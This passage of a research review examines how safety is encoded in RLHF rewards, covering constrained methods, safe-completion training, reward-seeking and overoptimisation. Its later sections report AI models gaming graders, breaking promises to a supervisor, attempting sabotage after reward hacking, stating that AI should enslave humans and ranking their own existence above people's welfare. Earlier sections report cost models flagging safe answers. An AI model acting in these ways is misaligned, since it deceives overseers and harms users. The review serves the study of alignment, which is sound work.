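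A limit on average cost lets answers that are safer than necessary offset unsafe ones, which a prohibition would not allow. The size of the offset depends on the cost model's scale, which partly reflects how consistently annotators agreed. A refusal that everyone calls harmless can get a cost low enough to offset several unsafe answers, even though it does nothing to reduce the harm from them.

Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0), so every safe answer counts as 0, however safe it is. The two answers above now average 0.4, which breaks the limit. An average of non-negative numbers is 0 only if they all are, so the limit applies to every answer. In training, safe answers affect the policy only through their helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. The weight on the penalty never falls, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training manageable, so the prohibition on unsafe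 answers isn't absolute.

They compared this method with Safe RLHF on two small models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
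| Llama 3.2 3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca results show the averaging problem. Safe RLHF's average cost of −12.50 was far below the limit, yet more than 9% of its answers were unsafe. The rectified method lowered the average cost only slightly further but cut the unsafe share to 4%. It also raised the average helpfulness score by 1.01, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71.

Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for these tests, so the policy may have learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. GPT-4's judgements are a more independent check, though they cover a different set of prompts. GPT-4 preferred the rectified method by an even wider margin, but it also classed 28% of the method's Alpaca answers as unsafe.

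The formula for ideal training from the opening section gives the best policy under a limit that applies to every answer:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z for every safe answer, and q(y) = 0 for every unsafe one

This is the reference model conditioned on safety and then reweighted by helpfulness. In the earlier four-answer example with rewards graded by utility, the harmful answer would have zero probability, while the other three would keep their proportions of 55, 37 and 8. A policy can therefore obey an absolute prohibition and still learn a full ranking of the permitted answers. For the constraint reading to be true, it isn't enough that the objective includes a constraint. The reward must also contain little information about how permitted answers compare.

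### Uncertain averages and unreliable cost models

A model can meet a limit on average cost in training and still exceed it on new prompts, because training only estimates the average from a sample. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) reserve some prompts for a final test. They train on the rest under a stricter constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay within the limit. They then use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the trained model's average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

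They allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model, and none of their 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model returned one. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials are barely enough to test it, since a true failure rate of 9.5% would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to Safe RLHF's by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and 46% to 29% on harmlessness.

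The guarantee covers only the average, so safe answers can still compensate for unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without safety labels, so its zero is as arbitrary as an ordinary reward model's. An average cost below 0 therefore doesn't show that a typical answer is safe. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by requiring the policy's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a set margin. Any constant added to all the scores for a prompt then cancels out.

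Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons distort the cost model even when it is also trained on labels. Five answers to a prompt provide five labels but ten comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels, and the model can then assign a safe answer a positive cost because it is slightly more harmful than another safe answer.

They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, one answer said this wasn't realistic without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this answer 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as unsafe. Some reward models similarly give low scores to the names of groups, whatever the question.

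Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement cost model on 2,500 answers labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons. They tested both cost models on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy. The original classified 94 as safe and the replacement classified 786 as safe, of which human experts confirmed 714. The original must therefore have rejected more than 600 safe answers. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy Dai and colleagues reported, though the new dataset deliberately includes safe answers with alarming vocabulary.

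They also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, which applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. Human judges compared the resulting policy with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They called the new policy's answer less harmful 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times. They called the new policy's answer more helpful 602 times and Safe RLHF's 503 times. The cost model and the penalty changed together, so we can't tell which change helped.

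Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", so the averaging problem remains. They argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle because training would focus on the worst violation. Peng and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, though their method averages the violations instead of targeting the worst one.

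### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI took a different approach for GPT-5, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Safe-completion training evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request. Earlier models such as o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. When Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts requesting the same technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance, it answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the more explicit one.

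It begins with supervised examples of three kinds of response. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give general information without operational detail when a topic is restricted, and otherwise to refuse with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then uses two scores for each answer to a safety-related prompt:

- Safety, s, is 1 if the answer complies fully with OpenAI's policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation. Minor or borderline violations fall in between.
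- Helpfulness, h, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can score highly by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives and explaining a refusal clearly.

The reward is their product, h × s. An invented example shows how this differs from a weighted sum:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | h × s | h + 0.3 × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but unsafe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Partial and safe | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
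| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The product ranks the partial answer higher, while the sum ranks the unsafe one higher. Raising the safety weight above 0.4 would correct the sum's ranking in this case, and a weight above 1 would put every fully safe answer ahead of every fully unsafe one. But the developer has to find such a weight, and the sum still rewards extra helpfulness in an answer that is already unsafe, which the product does not.

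Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints". But their reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, so it is strict only when safety is 0. Above zero, the policy can trade some safety for more helpfulness. For example, a fully helpful answer with a minor violation (h = 1.0, s = 0.7) receives a reward of 0.7, which is more than a fully compliant but partial answer receives if its helpfulness is below 0.7.

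The product is a flawed measure of utility because it can't go below 0. A recipe for a poison and a safe but completely useless answer get the same reward, although the recipe could do far more harm. In the example, the bare refusal scores 0.1 higher than the unsafe answer, and the partial answer scores 0.5 higher than the refusal. If the reference model gave all three answers equally often, ideal training with β at 0.1 would produce the partial answer 99.1% of the time, the refusal 0.7% and the unsafe answer 0.2%. Most of the reward's range here separates one acceptable answer from another, whereas the constraint reading predicts that most of it would separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

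Under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse to give general information it could otherwise provide if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

### Safe-completions compared with refusals

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training by building two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. Human reviewers then compared the versions' answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each set of comparisons. The reviewers didn't know which version had written which answer, and they used their own judgement of what was safe because they hadn't seen OpenAI's policy.

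Raters judged 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. Safe-completion training also cut the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third.

In OpenAI's automated grading of about 9,000 prompts, safety improved mainly where the user's intent was unclear. Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. But that scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2 and useful alternatives 3, so it favours a model trained to offer education and alternatives. The reviewers' choices of the more helpful answer are better evidence, but the reviewers hadn't made the requests themselves, and a user with a harmful aim might find the alternatives no help.

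Refusal training mainly rewards a model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse, while safe-completion training also rewards better answers within the permitted range. The reviewers' judgments suggest that the model learned something useful from this finer grading. However, the safe-completion version was also trained on different supervised examples, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

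Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, though this comparison was less controlled. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers as safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful by 56% to 32%. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderate or high in severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

GPT-5 also differs from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability. In the controlled comparison on the same biology prompts, safe-completion training made answers more helpful but no safer overall, so those other differences probably explain part of GPT-5's clear lead over o3 in biological safety.

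### Other designs since 2025

OpenAI had earlier developed rule-based rewards, which divide a safety policy into clauses and give the model feedback on each one. Yuan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for answers that both comply with policy and are more helpful. This preference balances the two aims without an explicit formula.

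*SafeSearch* (2025), on language models that search the web, gives unsafe answers a negative reward and raises the reward of policy-compliant answers as they become more helpful. A dangerous answer therefore scores below a useless one, which isn't possible when helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, as OpenAI does. *SafeSearch* also rewards or penalises each search query, because searching makes answers more helpful but can make them riskier.

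*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a weighted sum as the reward for models that can ask clarifying questions, with safety meant to outweigh everything else. The reward subtracts points for refusing a harmless request and adds a small bonus for brevity. Earlier rewards of this kind discouraged clarification on risky prompts because they gave too much weight to short exchanges.

A reward that adds up points for separate criteria can rank an unsafe answer above a safe refusal. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 0.5 for a safe answer to a sensitive prompt and 1.0 for compliance. If these points simply add up, an unsafe answer that complies gets 1.0 and a safe refusal gets 0.5. Refusing such a prompt may well be wrong, but answering it unsafely is hardly better.

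*AUDITPLAN* (2026) has the model commit to a plan before it answers, in which it must correctly identify the threat in the prompt. If the plan is correct, the main part of the reward is +2 for a safe answer and −2 for an unsafe one. If the plan is well-formed but incorrect, a safe answer gets −0.5 and an unsafe one gets 0, so the model does better by being unsafe unless the reward's other terms reverse this. Penalising safe answers in this case makes sense as a way to stop a model from refusing everything without understanding why, but not as an estimate of how good the answer is for anyone.

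A separate safety term can still make a large difference. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained AI agents on tasks with restricted permissions, using automatic checks instead of human judgements. Breaking the rules reduced an agent's task reward by a set amount. Before training, the agents completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training with the penalty raised this to 91.7%, while training on the task reward alone lowered it to 25.0%.

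### Does a separate safety term rule out a single utility?

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains an agent on a single number based on a judge's comparisons of whole runs. The method turns these comparisons into a score between 0 and 3, adds points for correct formatting and subtracts a penalty for length. The paper claims that the comparisons capture safety preferences that scalar rewards commonly miss, such as refusing early instead of aborting late. But the agent's final reward is also a scalar, so if earlier rewards missed this preference, the reason was what they measured.

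For a limit on average cost, the mathematics points the same way. Huang and colleagues prove that, if some policy can meet the limit with room to spare, the best constrained policy is also the best policy for ordinary RLHF with one modified reward. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the same form for steering a model without retraining it:

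q(y) = p₀(y) × exp((R(y) − λ × C(y))/β) / Z

Once the weight λ is known, Safe RLHF's reward and cost models can be combined into a single reward, R − λC. Dai and colleagues got poor results with fixed weights, which shows that a suitable weight is hard to find and train with, but not that none exists. Keeping the scores separate makes the reward easier to control, because a developer can choose a limit on C and let the algorithm find the weight.

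However, the weight it finds, λ, depends on the training prompts, so it does not measure how bad the harm is. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues call it a "shadow price", an economist's term for what a slightly looser limit would be worth. Suppose harmful answers have a cost of +1 and all others −1, and the limit allows 5% of all answers to be harmful. On attack prompts, the reference model complies and refuses equally often, the reward is 2 for complying and 0 for refusing, and β is 1. If attacks make up 10% of prompts, the policy can comply with half of them, and λ is 1. If attacks make up half of the prompts, it can comply with only a tenth of them, and λ rises to 2.1.

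The harmful answer does the same damage in both cases, but its penalty has more than doubled because the training data contain more attacks. A utility would weigh harm by its effect on people. R − λC could still be a utility if R and C measured benefit and harm accurately and the developer chose the limit to produce the right trade-off between them. Dai and colleagues instead chose their limit to control how often harmful answers appear, which is a reasonable aim.

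An absolute limit on every answer is harder to reconcile with utility, because it implies that no amount of help can justify any chance of a forbidden answer. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is forbidden at any probability, no such gamble exists. No single utility function can therefore represent the preferences of a developer who wants an absolute limit, although a large enough finite penalty can make violations as rare as the developer likes.

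## What the trained model learns from the reward

However carefully a developer designs the reward, the policy never reads it. The scores only determine how training changes the policy's weights. In the simplest version of this method, called policy gradient, an answer y changes the weights like this:

change in weights ∝ (r(y) − average reward) × (the direction that makes y more likely)

PPO and the KL penalty modify this rule, but answers that score above average still become more likely and those that score below it less likely. The algorithm learns only from answers the policy writes. An excellent answer with a one-in-a-million chance of being written probably won't appear in 100,000 samples, and if it doesn't, its high reward will have no effect. A reward model could therefore contain a good estimate of utility that the policy never fully learns.

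### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever processing inside the network led to the rewarded behaviour. He thought people were mistaken to expect a trained model to want reward, and to treat reward as a measure of how good an outcome is.

A robot rewarded for putting litter in a bin might learn to grab anything near the centre of its view that looks like litter. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) borrows this example from Turner. The habit makes no reference to reward. It needn't match the developer's intention either, because training also strengthens anything that regularly accompanies reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting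 a coin and learned to run to the right instead.

If Turner is right, a model trained on a perfect measure of utility might still not pursue utility. The utility reading could still be true, since it is a claim about the scores, but we could not infer from it that the trained model pursues utility.

The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an early objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of the disagreement is about which algorithms people have in mind. A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward aims at reward by construction, whereas PPO only uses reward to adjust a policy.

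A more serious reply is that, before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from its training text about graders, reward and AI systems that pursue it. Turner had expected an agent to form other habits long before it could learn what reward was. He has since accepted that reward-directed reasoning could be present from the start and that training could strengthen it. He still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model that reliably prefers getting the reward to finishing the task.

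Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict which motivations training would favour. They imagine a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. A model motivated by reward could earn the maximum. So could a model with some other long-term goal that first had to get through training, or one with a patchwork of drives, such as one for passing tests and another for scoring well with the reward model. All three would behave alike in training. On an unfamiliar task, though, the patchwork may include no drive that leads to the high-scoring action, and training would then strengthen a more general motive that does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no extra reasoning about why reward is useful.

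Mallen and Shlegeris point out, however, that training stops well short of the highest possible reward. Many models probably finish training without trying certain cheats that would have been rewarded, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining.

### Changing what the model believes the grader wants

A model that acts to satisfy the grader and one that acts as its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts, and trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences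 swapped. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that both copies do what their documents say the grader rewards.

Naming a second authority matters because, when the documents in preliminary work described only one, models inferred that the others must want the same thing. A model that switched to the coding style the grader liked might therefore have been trying to please the user.

The researchers applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job.

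| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, and it then kept its promise even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

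The researchers also used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preference grew during the run, while its choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed little. So the late version hadn't simply become more responsive to anything it read about authority.

They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. It also gave higher readings for two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests. On one coding preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second.

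However, a model can cheat without caring about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped. Such cheating can be a narrow habit, as Turner would expect.

The o3 result counts against the idea that trained models have no use for beliefs about reward, and it is also some evidence against Turner's remaining doubt. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, as a model that put reward before the task would. But Turner's prediction is about a model that does this reliably across many kinds of task, and two tests of honesty can't establish that. One transcript shows similar behaviour in a different setting. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text indicated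 that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. Because the run rewarded capabilities, the result may not carry over to a chatbot trained on human comparisons. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog adds that a model can be wrong about what earns reward, for example by correctly recognising a safety test but concluding that the test rewards obeying every instruction.

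All three readings of the reward allow for reward-seeking, but none predicts it. A reward-seeker trained on prohibitions would avoid what it believed the grader prohibited, and one trained on utility would be useful when it believed the grader scored usefulness. In either case, its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what the reward contained.

### Which words change

A more direct approach is to compare a model's word choices before and after training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of a small Llama 2 model answer 1,000 questions. For each token in the answers, they checked how the base model ranked it given the same question and the answer up to that point. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three.

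The tokens that changed most were often stylistic words, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", along with words that begin apologies and refusals. Facts mostly came from positions where the two models agreed. Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches a style, and that the knowledge is already in the base model. When they gave the base 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a fixed prompt with three examples in the desired style, it matched or beat the chat version in their evaluation.

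At first sight this favours the constraint reading, since a filter would leave most of the model alone. The formula for ideal training shows why it doesn't. Suppose the policy has written the beginning of an answer, s, and now chooses a token t. Adding up the ideal probabilities of all the answers that continue in each way gives:

q(t | s) = p₀(t | s) × V(s, t) / V(s)

V(s) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s. Ideal training therefore changes a token's probability only to the extent that the token changes this average. If the reward only serves to forbid some outputs, V(s) is the probability that the reference model would finish s without writing something annotators flag.

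Suppose the reference model complies with a request for nerve gas 99 times in 100, and that its refusals, and only its refusals, begin with "Sorry". Ideal training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 1% to 100% and changes nothing after it. Only one token in a 100-token refusal has then changed, although the model has gone from almost always complying to always refusing. A count of unchanged tokens therefore can't measure how much training changed the model's behaviour.

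It can't distinguish the readings either. If the excellent, adequate, poor and harmful answers in the earlier example each began with a different word, all three rewards would change only the probabilities of the first word, but the resulting policies would differ greatly in how well they served people.

The choice of words that change is more informative than the number of changes. A prohibition gives a model no reason to add "Thank you for reaching out" to an answer that was already acceptable, but a reward for approval might. Imitation of example answers would explain the greeting equally well, though. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models and found that between 5% and 7% of tokens shifted strongly in each pair. Only one pair included a model trained with RLHF; the tuned models in the other two had only imitated example answers. Most of the pattern could therefore come from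 supervised fine-tuning, which happens before any training on reward.

*Nudging* (2024) compared base and trained versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo and found that their most likely tokens differed more often where the base model was uncertain. Any reward could produce this pattern. If V triples a token's odds, a token at 40% becomes more likely than one at 60%, but a token at 1% remains much less likely than one at 99%.

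Later studies have looked at reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained to solve mathematics problems. In one version, more than 98% of positions had almost the same token probabilities as in the base model. In the other, which was trained without a KL penalty, the figure was over 83%. The changes were largest near the start of an answer and rose a little again at the end.

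The Qwen team then swapped tokens between the models. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the improvement in accuracy. The improvement disappeared when a similarly small share of the base model's tokens was inserted into the trained model's answers. Where training changed the probabilities, it mostly shifted them among tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

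A reward for right answers has the same form as a reward that only penalizes flagged outputs, with wrong answers in place of flagged ones. So training with a simple filter can make a model much better at mathematics if the filter removes wrong answers. The constraint reading therefore does not imply that RLHF achieves little, because a filter's effect depends on which outputs it removes.

Both this study and *The Imitation Game* (2026), which repeated Lin and colleagues' measurement on reasoning tasks, found that supervised fine-tuning changed far more of the base model's token choices than reinforcement learning did. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot therefore combines a large effect of supervised fine-tuning with a smaller effect of reinforcement learning.

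### How much has to be added

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that training brings out what a model already knows. Critics, including Lambert, object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that the two sides need a common measure, and propose the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt.

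For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model could take megabytes or even gigabytes, but after post-training a far shorter program achieved the same result. The pretrained model was therefore already capable of this performance, but it sometimes needed a lot of added information to reach it, and post-training built that information into the model.

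This helps explain how comparisons can have such large effects. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 100,000 choices carry at most 12.5 kilobytes. That is hardly enough to teach a model chemistry, but it could be enough to teach it when to use the chemistry it already knows. The same amount could hold a list of prohibitions or a rough ranking of good answers, so the small size doesn't favour either reading of RLHF.

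Post-training sometimes changes more than the last steps of a model's processing, although "superficial" can suggest otherwise. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training made some models worse at a judgement about texts, even though the models still contained the information about the text. The change involved weights in the early layers and altered how the models drew on the text when processing the question. Neither a filter on finished answers nor a reward for utility would explain this, so it looks like a side effect. The finding concerns post-training as a whole, not RLHF specifically.

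### How deep safety training goes

Lin and colleagues found that the gap between base and chat models shrinks as an answer goes on. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for harmful requests. Safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. Refusal can be partly separable from a model's other abilities.

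Part of this shallowness follows from the formula, since an answer's first words usually settle whether it is a refusal. But a complete filter would act at any point where the rest of the answer could still be acceptable or unacceptable. In practice, when a policy refuses from the first word, the algorithm has few later decisions to learn from. The reward model may well score a harmful ending very low, but the policy may seldom write one during training. Shallow safety in the policy is therefore poor evidence that the reward model's representation of harm is shallow.

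A graded reward would have the same problem. Once the policy begins nearly every answer in the preferred way, training does little to improve the answers that begin badly, whether the reward measures harm, approval or utility.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The formula treats each prompt separately, but real training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so the reward for answers to one question can also affect its answers to another.

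Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't say so. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, even though the code was the same.

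This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no reward and no annotators, so it isn't evidence about what reward models contain. It is evidence against the view that fine-tuning adds a rule about one kind of output and leaves the rest alone. Insecure code in answer to an innocent request is evidence about what sort of assistant is writing, and training on such answers seems to have made the model more likely to act like that sort of assistant everywhere. If that explanation is right, a policy trained on refusals might also learn something general, such as caution, from comparisons that annotators made one at a time.

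Reinforcement learning can do the same. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users in evaluations, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent, even though training had rewarded it only for passing the coding tests.

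One of their remedies, known as inoculation prompting, was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The environments and the reward stayed the same, and only the meaning of the rewarded behaviour changed. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and say it can still leave unwanted behaviour. Even so, it is the clearest evidence here that knowing everything about a reward wouldn't be enough to predict how the model will behave.

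### From chat to agentic tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the cheating model ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools over many steps. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

Both readings can explain this gap. On the constraint reading, the model learned a set of prohibitions for conversation that didn't apply elsewhere. A reward that measured utility perfectly in conversations would also have left the gap if training included no agentic tasks, because the policy gradient is computed only from situations the policy meets in training. Mallen and Shlegeris cite this model as an example of motivation that depends on context, since it favoured cheating when coding and behaved well in conversation.

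The result rules out the possibility that safety training gave this model a general concern for people's welfare that guided everything it did. The model had also learned to misbehave in coding environments specifically, which probably made its agentic behaviour harder to repair. A model without that history might apply what it learned in chat more broadly.

### Do models have preferences of their own?

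The trained model could have something like a utility function whether or not the reward was one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or so. They fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

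Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of utilities fits its choices well. The fit was better for larger and more capable models. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, including some that ranked a model's own existence above people's welfare.

One objection is that the answers are unstable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested preferences that earlier work had attributed to language models and found them highly sensitive to the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues guarded against one such effect by asking each question with the options in both orders. But if a model always picks the first option, each outcome wins half the time and the fitted utilities come out equal. The model then looks indifferent between the outcomes,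 even though its choices depended only on position. Forcing a choice also prevents a model from answering that it has no preference, which may be true for many pairs.

A good fit wouldn't prove that the model has goals, either. Human writers largely agree that curing a disease is better than losing a pencil, so a model that predicts their writing well will rank many outcomes consistently. But it might not act on that ranking when carrying out a task.

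On the utility reading, a policy that learned the reward well should make coherent choices. But coherence that grows with general ability is at least as much evidence of pretraining's influence. That fits easily with the constraint reading, because a filter preserves the reference model's ranking of acceptable answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma already differ over "freedom" and "love" before instruction training, which makes a pretraining origin more plausible. The troubling values are harder to explain on the utility reading, since few annotators would knowingly reward a chatbot for ranking itself above people. Those values could have come from the pretraining text or from gaps in what the comparisons covered.

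## Whether higher reward leaves people better off

If RLHF approximates human utility, a language model that scores higher should do people more good, even when all its answers are already acceptable. Testing this requires a measure of benefit other than the approval that the reward model learned to predict, and the best-known success of RLHF lacks one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a 2022 result in which raters preferred an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to one with 175 billion that had no comparable training. That preference doesn't show whether the smaller model's answers were more often correct or led to better decisions.

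### Overoptimisation

Training can keep raising a learned reward while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

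They used two methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With both, the gold score rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

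The constant a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

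Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall in quality is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the reward can't explain the fall. If reward were true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, hard optimisation would partly favour answers whose errors happened to raise their reward, but quality would still rise with reward.

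*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* has a small example that can be worked through in full. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives three answers a true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, so that the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Ideal training then gives:

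| β | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

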